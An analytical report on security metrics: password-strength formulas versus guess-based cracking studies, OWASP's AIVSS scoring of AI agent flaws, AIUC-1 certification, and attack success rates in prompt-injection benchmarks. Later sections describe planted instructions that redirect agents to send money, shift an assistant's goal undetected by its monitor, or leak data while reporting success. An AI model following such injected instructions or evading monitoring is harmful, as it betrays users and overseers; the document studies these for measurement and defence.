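*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reached more optimistic conclusions three years later, partly because it could draw on insurers' data. It ranked reducing the number of exposed systems and services first and fast patching second, because both did well across multiple studies. Eleven of its 18 studies came from industry, but commercial bias is a less likely explanation for these two measures' results because they are mostly routine maintenance, which is hard to sell. The review still found that few of the studies could establish cause. In one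 study of web hosting companies, size alone explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

How much selection matters depends on the decision. An insurer can use an expired certificate as a sign of carelessness even if attackers never get in through it, but a company deciding what to fix needs to know what causes breaches. If companies renew their certificates only to improve their ratings, the sign will become less useful to the insurer, as Goodhart's law predicts.

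### A determined attack on one company

Liu and colleagues applied their method to five of the largest breaches of the period. An alarm threshold of 0.85 would have flagged JPMorgan Chase, Sony Pictures, eBay and Home Depot, but not Target, which scored 0.84. The same threshold also flagged about 10% of the organisations with no reported incident. The researchers cautioned that their method was not designed to predict politically motivated attacks on a particular organisation, such as the one on Sony. It did not account for who might want to attack a company, so its output is closer to the chance that an attack would succeed if someone tried.

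Even that chance depends on the attacker. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* cites a study of Google accounts in which a second login step on the user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones, so targeted attacks succeeded four times as often. A score based on ordinary claims mostly reflects ordinary attacks, so it would overstate how well this control works against an attacker who targets the company.

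Basic controls can still stop some capable attackers. Cyber Essentials grew out of a government investigation of attacks on several large organisations. According to Anne W, the attackers were capable but used simple techniques, and at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack. But an attacker who fails with a simple technique can try a harder one, and DSIT says the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks.

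An insurer with 10,000 customers can tolerate these errors because its profit depends on the average. A hospital that relies on one supplier for its patient records cannot spread its risk across many companies. A good rating means that companies like this supplier suffer fewer breaches, but it does not show whether the supplier could keep out a gang that targeted it to get into the hospital.

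## Password strength: from counting character types to counting guesses

Researchers have to wait for real attacks to test a company's security rating, but they can test passwords by attacking millions of them at once. They can then compare the number of guesses needed to crack each password with an older score based on its length and the types of character it contains.

Attackers guess passwords in two settings. In an online attack, they enter guesses on a login page, where the website can block an account after a few failures. In an offline attack, they have stolen the website's password file. The file normally contains hashes, which are scrambled values that a program can compute from a password but cannot reverse. The attackers hash one guess after another and look for a match, limited only by their time and equipment.

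### Scoring a password by its features

NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, first published in 2004, expresses the strength of passwords in bits of entropy. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a random choice among 2 to the power *k* passwords has *k* bits. Ten random characters from a standard keyboard have about 66 bits. People do not choose at random, so the guideline uses much lower values for passwords that they make up themselves:

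- 4 bits for the first character
- 2 bits for each of the next seven
- 1.5 bits for each character from the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 bit for each one after that
- 6 extra bits if the rules require both capitals and non-alphabetic characters
- up to 6 extra bits if the system rejects passwords found in a large dictionary.

Under a rule that requires mixed characters but has no dictionary check, "Password1!" scores 4 + 7 × 2 + 2 × 1.5 + 6 = 27 bits, which corresponds to 2^27, or about 134 million, possibilities. The formula mainly rates sets of rules, but NIST also suggested using it to grade individual passwords.

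The values for each character came from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had asked people to guess the next letter in English text and found that later letters were easier to guess than the first. NIST had little data on real passwords, because system administrators were reluctant to share any, and it called the formula a "very rough rule of thumb". It also expected many people to satisfy the rule about mixed characters by putting a capital at the start and a symbol at the end. In systems that used it, NIST's dictionary check should have rejected "Password1!" as a simple variant of "password".

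### How a cracking program finds "Password1!"

A cracking program starts with common passwords and words, then changes them in the ways people do. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues measured these habits in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), using samples of one to five million passwords. The samples came from 32 million passwords that a hacker had stolen from RockYou, a maker of social network applications. When people combined digits with other characters, 77% put the digits at the end, and the most common choice was a single 1. In passwords with capitals, 89% of seven-letter strings were either all capitals or had only the first letter capitalised. The exclamation mark was the third most popular symbol.

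An attacker could take the 100 most common words and try each with those two patterns of capitals, the ten most common numbers and the ten most common symbols. That takes 100 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 guesses, including "Password1!". The entropy formula gives 134 million guesses, about 6,700 times as many. An attacker with a list of leaked passwords could find "Password1!" even sooner. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the 2025 revision of the guideline, gives it as an example of a password from previous breaches.

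The attack-based measure of a password's strength is its guess number, the number of guesses a cracking program makes before reaching it.

### The formula against leaked passwords

Weir and colleagues tested whether the entropy formula predicts how many passwords an attacker can guess. They sorted five million of the RockYou passwords by popularity to make a guessing list, then tried it on a separate million.

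Under the formula, an attacker's chance of success is the number of guesses divided by 2 to the power of the entropy. A minimum length of eight characters, with no other rule, gives 18 bits. NIST's lowest security level accepted a 1 in 1,024 chance that an attacker would guess a given password, so a website with this rule could allow 2 to the power 18, divided by 1,024, or 256 guesses. The researchers made the permitted number of guesses for four minimum lengths:

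| Minimum length | Estimated entropy | Guesses allowed | Passwords cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 characters | 16 bits | 64 | 3.21% |
| 8 characters | 18 bits | 256 | 6.04% |
| 9 characters | 19.5 bits | 724 | 7.19% |
| 10 characters | 21 bits | 2,048 | 7.12% |

The formula predicted a success rate of just under 0.1% in every row. With an eight-character minimum, the attack's actual success rate was about 62 times that. Raising the minimum from seven characters to nine increased the actual rate, because the formula allowed far more extra guesses than the added length justified.

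The formula also underrated some passwords. It implied that 65,536 guesses would crack every password in the seven-character group, but 50,000 guesses cracked only a little over a quarter of them. The formula treats all guesses as equally likely to succeed, but in practice the first few succeed often and later ones rarely. It so overrates weak passwords and underrates strong ones, and changing the number of bits for each character cannot correct both errors.

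A blocklist, a list of passwords that users may not choose, helped considerably. With the 50,000 most common passwords banned and a seven-character minimum, the permitted 4,096 guesses cracked 0.85% of passwords, still almost nine times the rate the formula predicted.

RockYou had not enforced these minimum lengths, so the researchers simulated each rule by selecting the passwords that happened to satisfy it. They therefore could not see how people choose passwords when a website enforces the rule.

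### Guess numbers under different rules

For *Guess again (and again and again)* (2012), Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected 12,000 passwords from paid online participants, who created them under seven sets of rules. Most participants had to imagine that they needed a new email password because someone had broken into their account.

The researchers calculated guess numbers up to 50 trillion without making every guess. Their main program estimated from known passwords how often people use each pattern, such as eight letters followed by a digit and a symbol, and how often each word, number or symbol fills its place in the pattern. Multiplying these frequencies gives each candidate password's probability, and the program tries the most probable candidates first. To find a password's guess number, the researchers counted all the more probable candidates and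 added the password's position among those with the same probability.

The results for four of the rules, when the program had also trained on some of the volunteers' other passwords, were:

| Rule | Estimated entropy | Cracked within a billion guesses | Cracked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 characters | 18 bits | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| At least 8 characters, with a blocklist of five billion entries | 24 bits | 2.9% | 31.0% |
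| At least 8 characters, with four character types and a dictionary check | 30 bits | 1.4% | 26.4% |
| At least 16 characters | 30 bits | 9.5% | 14.6% |

The entropy formula gives the same rating to the rules requiring complex eight-character passwords and 16-character passwords. The complex eight-character passwords did better against an attacker who makes a billion guesses, but the 16-character passwords did better against one who can make trillions. The ranking depends on how many guesses the attacker can make, so a single strength figure cannot express it.

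Kelley and colleagues acknowledged that the formula ranked its three groups, at 18, 24 and 30 bits, correctly after 50 trillion guesses. It is therefore useful as a rough guide to offline attacks. But at a billion guesses the ranking is wrong, because the 24-bit blocklist rule outperformed the 30-bit rule requiring 16 characters. The formula also gives the same credit to any dictionary of at least 50,000 words, although the five-billion-entry blocklist worked much better than a standard dictionary.

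The study also showed why simulated rules can mislead. The program cracked 40.9% of the passwords created under the complex rule, but only 25.8% of those whose creators met its requirements without being told to. People who add symbols by choice probably take more care in other ways too, much as careful companies adopt more security controls.

The volunteers' passwords did not protect anything valuable. *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) extended the work to real university accounts.

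### Seventy million Yahoo passwords

A cracking program may try its guesses in a poor order. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* (2012) avoided this problem by calculating how well an attacker would do if they knew exactly which passwords were most popular.

Yahoo let Bonneau collect data on 69,301,337 users who logged in during 48 hours in May 2011. The software combined each password with a secret key and hashed the result, and the key was destroyed before the analysis began. Bonneau could therefore count how many people shared a password without learning what it was.

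The analysis expresses an attacker's success as the length of a random key that would be equally hard to guess. If ten guesses per account break a share *s* of accounts, the equivalent length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of 10/*s*. The Yahoo passwords came to 9.1 bits, so ten guesses per account would break about 1.8% of accounts. Bonneau rounds this to a rule of thumb of 10 bits, or about 1% of accounts. Against an offline attacker trying to break half of all accounts, the passwords were equivalent to a 21.6-bit random key.

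The entropy formula gives 14 bits for a six-character minimum with no other rule. Yahoo users who had signed up under such a minimum had 9.0 bits of protection against ten guesses and 21.6 bits against the offline attacker. The formula's estimate is therefore 5 bits too high for the first attack and 7.6 bits too low for the second.

Yahoo's newer sign-up form required a minimum password length and displayed a strength meter. Passwords created through an older form with neither feature had 9.2 bits of strength against online guessing and 20.7 bits against offline guessing. The newer form made almost no difference online and added only about one bit offline.

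Bonneau also showed why the average number of guesses would be a poor substitute for entropy. More than 20 of RockYou's 32 million users seemed to have random 128-bit passwords. These alone raise the average to at least 2^106 guesses, although most of the other passwords are far weaker. A real attacker gives up on the hardest accounts and breaks the easy ones.

This method needs a very large sample, and it rates whole populations rather than individual passwords. In a sample of almost 70 million users, 42.5% had a password that nobody else in the sample had. We can't tell much from such a password's popularity about how easily a program could construct it, so rating a single password still requires a cracking program.

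### When the cracking tool is badly configured

The number of guesses needed to crack a password depends on the cracking program and its settings. Bonneau points to two studies of the same leaked MySpace passwords. Cracking was about 100 times as efficient in the later study, simply because it used a better word list.

Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) examined this dependence in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*. They attacked 13,345 passwords with four automated methods and hired KoreLogic, a professional password-recovery company, to attack many of the same passwords. Two of the methods were the popular cracking tools Hashcat and John the Ripper, and the other two were academic programs that learn patterns from known passwords.

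Hashcat cracked about 2% of a set of complex passwords with its default rules for altering words, and 30% with rules from an experienced user. John the Ripper improved from under 3% to 29% when the researchers added rules from a cracking contest. An evaluator who ran either tool with its defaults would have concluded that almost all these passwords were safe.

Even well-configured tools gave different results. After a billion guesses, one of the academic programs had cracked 20% of the complex passwords, while Hashcat and John the Ripper had each cracked less than 3%. The number of guesses needed to crack a particular password often differed by orders of magnitude between methods, even when those methods cracked similar shares of a large set. The choice of method had less effect on comparisons between large groups of passwords, provided the researchers configured it well.

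A single guessing tool can rank two passwords wrongly. Suppose one tool guesses password A after a million tries and a second tool after a trillion, while both guess password B after a billion. The second tool alone would rate A as stronger than B, but an attacker using the first tool would crack A much sooner than B.

Ur and colleagues therefore proposed running several well-configured methods and taking the lowest guess number from any of them. In the example, A gets a million and B gets a billion, so A is correctly rated as weaker. By this combined measure, 30% of the complex passwords were cracked after just under 100 billion guesses. John the Ripper needed almost a trillion guesses to crack 30%, and Hashcat needed more than ten trillion.

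KoreLogic's professionals studied the passwords they had already cracked and wrote new rules to exploit the patterns they found. They eventually outperformed every automated method, though often only after billions or trillions of guesses. Up to 100 trillion guesses, the lowest guess count from any automated method was a conservative estimate of the professionals' performance. That count is still only an upper limit on the guesses an attacker needs, because a better method could find the password sooner. Results from adaptive attacks on AI agents have the same limitation.

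Carnegie Mellon turned this approach into a Password Guessability Service, which more than 30 universities used, according to USENIX (2017). Running several cracking programs is too slow for giving people advice on a website as they type. In *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016) proposed running neural networks on the user's own device to estimate how well a password resists guessing.

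### From composition rules to blocklists

NIST dropped the entropy formula in June 2017, according to the reference article *Password strength*. In the 2025 revision of the guideline, NIST also abandons composition rules, which require a mix of character types, in favour of length and blocklists. It explains that someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to respond to such rules with "Password1" or "Password1!". NIST tells services to check new passwords against a blocklist of leaked passwords, dictionary words and obvious choices such as the service's own name. In *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*, the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed an earlier draft, in which NIST also told services to allow passwords of at least 64 characters.

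The guess counts suggest that composition rules have some benefit. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the program cracked 26.4% of passwords under the complex rule and 63.0% under the plain eight-character rule, although the dictionary check accounts for some of that difference. NIST argues that the benefit is smaller than people once thought and that the burden on users is severe. The 16-character passwords support this argument, because they resisted the largest attacks better than those under the complex rule, and Kelley and colleagues had found them easier to use by many measures.

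NIST advises against very large blocklists, even though the five-billion-entry list worked well, because they frustrate people trying to choose a memorable password. The list only has to cover the passwords an online attacker could try before the website limits attempts. Protection against offline attacks also depends on the website, which can use a slow hashing method so that each guess takes longer.

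Making a password longer or more complex does not protect it against phishing or software that records keystrokes. Guess numbers measure how well a password resists guessing. These studies did not compare them with actual break-ins, so they do not answer Herley's objection that passwords can be provably stronger without making accounts safer.

### Why researchers could test this measure

Attacking passwords is cheap. Ur and colleagues made a quadrillion guesses in three days with one graphics card that cost about $500. Each guess is either right or wrong, so determining whether an attack succeeded takes no judgment, unlike determining the scope of a software flaw under CVSS.

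In 2004, few researchers could see real passwords, so Shannon's experiments with English text were a reasonable substitute. After the passwords stolen from RockYou leaked in 2009, researchers could check any formula against millions of real ones.

Researchers also understood how attackers work. KoreLogic's professionals used their own word lists and rules with John the Ripper and Hashcat, which researchers could also download. Researchers could therefore measure how far their automated tests fell short of an expert attack and improve the tests until the gap was small.

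## AIVSS: scoring an agent by its features

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates a security flaw in an AI agent from 0 to 10. It starts with the flaw's CVSS severity score and raises it according to what the agent can do, such as act without approval or use powerful tools. Like the old password formula, it is an attribute-based measure.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, runs the AIVSS project. TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) dates version 0.5, a draft, to July 30, 2025. Huang (2026), the project's leader, announced version 0.8 on March 19, 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Spektion, a security company, still listed 0.8 as current in mid-2026.

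### Ten ways an agent can make a flaw worse

OWASP argues that an agent's abilities multiply the harm a flaw can do. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool. OWASP considers the same flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without asking anyone.

The assessor rates ten factors, giving each 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is present but limited, and 1 if it is unrestricted:

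| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | The agent acts alone in critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers |
| Language | The agent accepts only structured inputs | Plain-language instructions directly drive its actions |
| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
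| Non-determinism | The same input always gives the same result | Results vary widely and safeguards are weak |
| Opacity | Logs make every decision traceable | Nobody can trace why the agent acted |
| Persistence | The agent has no memory | It keeps long-term memory between sessions |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It takes part in complex coordination with other agents |
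| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can change its own tools, or write and run code |

The assessor then adds up the ratings, so all ten factors count equally. Suppose one agent can pay invoices without approval, but has no memory and keeps complete logs. Another can only read documents and needs approval for everything, but has a long memory and makes decisions that can't be traced. If they match on the other six factors, their ratings add up to the same total, although only the first can send money to a thief. OWASP lists which factors matter most for each type of risk, but the formula does not use that list.

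### Computing a score

Two formulas turn the ratings into a score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the flaw's severity score and the maximum, and the uplift fills part of it. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong. By default, the threat multiplier is 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1.00.

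In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift the goal of an online assistant little by little, until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting the software that monitors it. The attack is difficult and does limited harm, so its CVSS score is only 2.1. OWASP gives full marks for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and half a mark for autonomy, which makes a factor sum of 6.5:

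uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08

The flaw scores 7.1. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, so the flaw's rating has risen from low to high. Strong defences would reduce the score to 7.08 × 0.67 = 4.7, which is medium.

This result depends on a questionable rating. OWASP gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification because the attack changes its goal. But under OWASP's definitions, a 1 is for an agent that can alter its tools or the way it runs, or write and execute code. An agent that can change only its own instructions or settings gets 0.5. With a 0.5, the factor sum is 6.0 and the flaw scores 6.7, which is medium. OWASP tells users to ignore small differences within a band but to act on those that cross a boundary, so this rating could change what a company fixes.

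AIVSS also counts some abilities twice. Assessors scoring the CVSS part are supposed to consider every other system the agent could reach through its tools and its links to other agents. Tools and multi-agent coordination then raise the score again because they are also scored as factors.

The default threat multiplier treats a demonstrated attack as almost equivalent to a real one. OWASP reasons that attacks on agents are often plain text that anyone can copy, and that AI tools can quickly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. Both points are plausible, but in Allodi and Massacci's data on ordinary software, most flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attack. If the attack on the assistant were only theoretical, the flaw would score 4.7 instead of 7.1, so this choice affects the score as much as strong defences do.

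### Agents in which every flaw is critical

The formula leaves less room between mild and severe flaws as the agent becomes more capable. With the default multiplier and no mitigation, the scores look like this:

| Factor sum | Flaw with CVSS 2.0 | Flaw with CVSS 5.0 | Flaw with CVSS 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

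If all ten factors are 1, the formula simplifies to:

AIVSS = CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × 0.97 = 9.7 + 0.03 × CVSS

Every flaw in such an agent scores between 9.7 and 10.0, all in the critical band. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so they cannot use the score to decide which flaw to fix first. If attackers are already using the flaws, the multiplier is 1.00 and every flaw scores exactly 10, whatever its CVSS score.

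This can happen even when an agent's factor sum is below its maximum. OWASP's example orchestrator, an agent that directs other agents, has a factor sum of 9.5, so with the default multiplier, any unmitigated flaw in it scores at least 9.2.

If the assessor uses the same factor ratings, multiplier and mitigation factor for every flaw in an agent, AIVSS ranks the flaws in the same order as CVSS, apart from ties created by rounding. OWASP defines the factors for the agent as a whole, but its examples rate how much each ability matters to a particular attack. In the assistant example, tools score 0 because the attack does not involve any. Any change in the order therefore comes from the assessor's judgments about relevance, or from differences between flaws in threat and mitigation.

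### The limit on credit for defences

No defence can reduce a score by more than a third, because the mitigation factor cannot go below 0.67. OWASP argues that agents behave too unpredictably for any tested defence to remove all the risk. It says the designers chose this limit by consensus, calls it provisional, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work.

Even with this limit, defences strongly affect a flaw's severity band. The highest possible score is 10, so a flaw can score at most 6.7 (medium) with strong defences and 8.3 (high) with partial ones. OWASP's most dangerous tool-misuse example, in which an attacker makes an agent infect a company's internal systems, scores 9.9 without defences and 6.6 with strong ones. The 6.6 is well below the flaw's CVSS score of 9.4, although OWASP describes CVSS as the floor to which an agent's abilities add risk.

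When all ten of an agent's factors are 1, the mitigation rating alone decides a flaw's severity band under the default multiplier. Every flaw is critical if the defences are weak, high if they are partial and medium if they are strong. A company that rates its own agent therefore has a strong incentive to call its defences strong, much as defence contractors had an incentive to report high compliance scores. OWASP does require evidence for a strong rating, since the defences must be validated and work reliably under real conditions.

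### Restricting the agent or patching the flaw

OWASP's best argument for AIVSS is that it can show when to restrict an agent as well as patch it. If a flaw has a low CVSS score and a large uplift, most of its AIVSS score comes from the agent's abilities. OWASP then recommends giving the agent fewer tools, less autonomy or a shorter memory, or having people supervise it more closely. In the assistant example, setting persistence and self-modification to 0 would lower the factor sum to 4.5 and the score from 7.1 to 5.5.

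This advice is useful for prompt injection, where a company may not be able to fully remove the weakness. But readers can't follow it from the final score alone. A score of 7.1 could describe the manipulated assistant, which needs restrictions, or an ordinary software flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1 and none of the ten factors, which needs a patch. Version 0.5 printed the CVSS score and the factor sum beside the result. In version 0.8, the main output is a single number and the components are optional supporting evidence, although OWASP's template for machine-readable reports requires them.

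OWASP goes further and says that patching without restricting the agent will not materially reduce its AIVSS risk. The formula does behave this way, since it would still give 6.3 if a patch reduced the assistant's CVSS score from 2.1 to 0. But a CVSS score of 0 means that the flaw does no harm, so an assessor should remove it from the list. The formula's result is therefore not evidence that patching is ineffective.

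OWASP also warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the steps on the scale are unequal. The same reasoning makes its own formula hard to justify, since it subtracts, multiplies and adds CVSS scores, whose steps are also unequal. The online tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* avoids this by using the ten factors to sort flaws into groups without doing arithmetic on their scores. OWASP is also developing decision trees for agents, which it intends people to use alongside AIVSS. The trees are based on SSVC, the alternative to CVSS that recommends an action instead of giving a number.

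### What the scores rest on

The only data in version 0.8 come from a December 2025 survey that asked project contributors to rank ten types of risk. OWASP calls the results an external validation signal, but the people surveyed had helped develop the system. The survey measured opinions about severity, not whether attacks occurred or how much damage they did.

The survey gives AIVSS little support, even as a test of opinion. Contributors ranked access control failures first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In OWASP's ten worked examples, unsafe interaction with critical systems comes seventh and goal manipulation tenth. The mismatch may be partly because each example is a single scenario, while contributors ranked whole categories.

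The average ratings of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP takes this narrow spread as support for its view that the risks are closely connected. But disagreement among contributors would produce the same pattern. If they had ranked the risks at random, all ten averages would have been near the middle.

Version 0.5 used a different formula:

AIVSS = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

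OWASP defended the average as deliberate, arguing that the flaw and the agent around it matter equally. But averaging could give a severe flaw a moderate score. In one example, a spy plants malicious code in a software library and takes over any computer that runs an agent built with it. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.3 but a factor sum of 1.0, so its AIVSS score was 5.0. In version 0.8 it scores 9.7.

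| Scenario | CVSS score in version 0.8 | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Access control failure | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Attack on an orchestrator | 9.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Impersonation | 7.4 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Attack on a critical system | 6.9 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
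| Missing logs | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

Every score rose by between 1.2 and 4.7 points. Version 0.8 rates seven of the ten scenarios critical, up from none in version 0.5. The scenarios are largely the same in both versions, although OWASP rewrote the attack on an orchestrator and raised its CVSS score from 8.3.

The new formula corrects a real fault, since a flaw that gives an attacker complete control should not be rated moderate just because the agent has few special abilities. OWASP justified the change by reasoning about examples such as the SQL injection flaw. It also drew on more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5, but it did not compare either formula with records of attacks.

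OWASP changed the ratings as well as the formula. In the library scenario, the factor sum rose from 1.0 to 6.5. OWASP had originally explained the low sum by calling this a traditional software attack that the agent's abilities did little to worsen. For the manipulated assistant, opacity, memory and self-modification all went from 0 to 1. OWASP may have revised what some factors mean, but these changes also show how much the ratings depend on judgment. OWASP chose the three-point scale to make ratings repeatable, but version 0.8 reports no test of whether independent assessors agree.

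OWASP also says in version 0.5 that it adjusted the factor ratings to match a ranking it had already set for the ten risks. The scores follow that ranking, except that two pairs of neighbouring risks swap places. OWASP chose the inputs to produce this agreement, so it is not evidence for the formula.

OWASP hopes organisations will pool their assessments, using methods that hide the details of their systems. Pooled assessments could show which ratings are common and where assessors disagree. To test whether high-scoring flaws cause more harm, researchers would also need records of what attackers did with the flaws.

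### AIUC-1: a certificate tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, based on checks of a company's policies and controls and on test attacks against the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs the scheme, helped publish version 0.8 of AIVSS, and OWASP provides a guide showing how AIUC-1 and AIVSS correspond.

The standard has 51 requirements, according to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and contributes to the standard. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with representatives of AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, describes three types of evidence: written policies, technical controls that reviewers check in the code, and adversarial testing. The first two are attribute-based and the third is attack-based.

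CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements of both kinds. A company must have monitoring, a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, and a way for users to give feedback and intervene. A reviewer can confirm that these exist without attacking the agent. The company must also have outsiders test, at least every three months, whether the agent strays outside its intended job or produces harmful outputs, such as dangerous advice, offensive content or deception.

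The certificate is valid for 12 months, and the company must continue the quarterly tests to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, another certified company. Quarterly tests are more frequent than a yearly audit, but developers can change an agent's model, instructions or tools between tests.

The tests involve thousands of simulated attacks. On the podcast, AIUC and Schellman say these protect against superficial audits, because an agent either passes or fails. That makes the certificate harder to get with paperwork alone. But a pass shows only that the agent met the required standard against those attacks, and a real attacker may try others.

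AIUC accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests itself. The company applying chooses its auditor, so it can favour a lenient one, as companies can with PCI DSS scanning firms. The company also decides which of its agents to submit, so customers need to check that the certificate covers the agent they plan to use.

AIUC uses insurance to counter the pressure to be lenient. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Lovable had become the first coding agent platform to earn the certificate, which comes with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market. On the podcast, AIUC and Schellman argue that linking tests to insurance gives the tester a financial stake in the result. An insurer may have to pay for the damage if a flaw is missed, whereas a PCI DSS scanning firm collects its fee either way.

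In *AIUC $40m*, a commentary on AIUC's $40 million fundraising, Neely (2026) goes further and argues that the insurance premium serves as an audit. In Neely's view, an insurer that charges for the risk of data leaks and manipulated agents would discipline companies faster than any written framework. Neely also advises company leaders to ask what the policy excludes.

Even a well-priced policy does not show that an agent is safe. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year for a policy that pays a fixed $1 million if an agent causes a serious loss. Ignoring other costs, the insurer makes money on average as long as the chance of a claim is below 5% a year. It would insure an agent with a 4% chance, which a hospital might consider far too high. The hospital would still learn more about the risk from the premium than from the certificate.

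The insurer also can lose no more than the policy limit. AIUC's premise, as Neely describes it, is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. If the limit were $1 million, the insurer would lose the same amount from that disaster as from a $1 million accident, so it would have little financial reason to look for the rarer, larger failure.

Insurance claims could eventually provide the evidence AIVSS lacks. If AIUC published claim rates alongside test results, researchers could check whether agents that resisted more simulated attacks later caused fewer losses. They would have to compare agents doing similar work, because a coding agent with access to a company's servers can do more damage than a customer service agent that only answers questions.

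## Attack success rates for AI agents

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to do what the attacker wants. Unlike an AIVSS score, it is measured by attacking the agent. Developers and researchers routinely use these rates to compare models and to show that a defence works.

### How an attack test runs

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulated environment in which researchers can attack agents without hurting anyone. It has four settings: an office with email, a calendar and stored files; a team's Slack chat; a travel agency; and a bank. Across the four settings, the agent has 74 tools for reading and changing the simulated data.

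Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. In the simulated bank, the user task might be to pay a bill stored in a file, and the injection task to send money to the attacker's account. The tester writes instructions for the injection task and plants them where a stranger could plausibly put text, such as inside the bill. The agent starts on the user task, reads the bill, and either ignores the planted instructions or follows them. When it stops, one program checks the accounts to see whether the attacker got the money, and another checks whether the agent paid the bill correctly.

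The first version combined every user task with every injection task in the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has grown since then. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations.

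The checks inspect the simulated data directly. Some other benchmarks use a second AI model to judge the result, but an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo reports three figures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user task, with no harmful side effects, despite the planted instructions.
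- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

The first two figures are necessary because an agent that refused to open any file would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Incompetence also lowers the rate. In the 2024 tests, the models solved less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, and the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the planted instructions but failed to carry them out. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in under 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to detect injections cut this to 8%.

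An attack can also succeed without disturbing the user's task, so testers have to record separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the task. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 245 cases in which agents used real online tools. Just over half of the attacks were stealthy, meaning they aimed to reach a malicious goal without alerting the user. In such a case, an agent could leak the user's data and still finish the task and report success.

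### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Many tests attack each case once, but a real attacker can often try again at almost no cost, for example by sending another email. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

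1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding after one attempt, 10% after ten, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. A rate that looks negligible in a single-attempt test can therefore mean that a persistent attacker is almost certain to succeed.

Real attempts are not independent, however, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others, and an attack that fails once in a hard situation will probably fail there again. Suppose two agents each face 100 test cases. Against the first agent, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the case. Against the second, attempts always succeed in one case and never in the other 99. Both agents have an attack success rate of 1% at one attempt. After 100 attempts at each case, the attacker will have succeeded in about 63 cases against the first agent but only one against the second.

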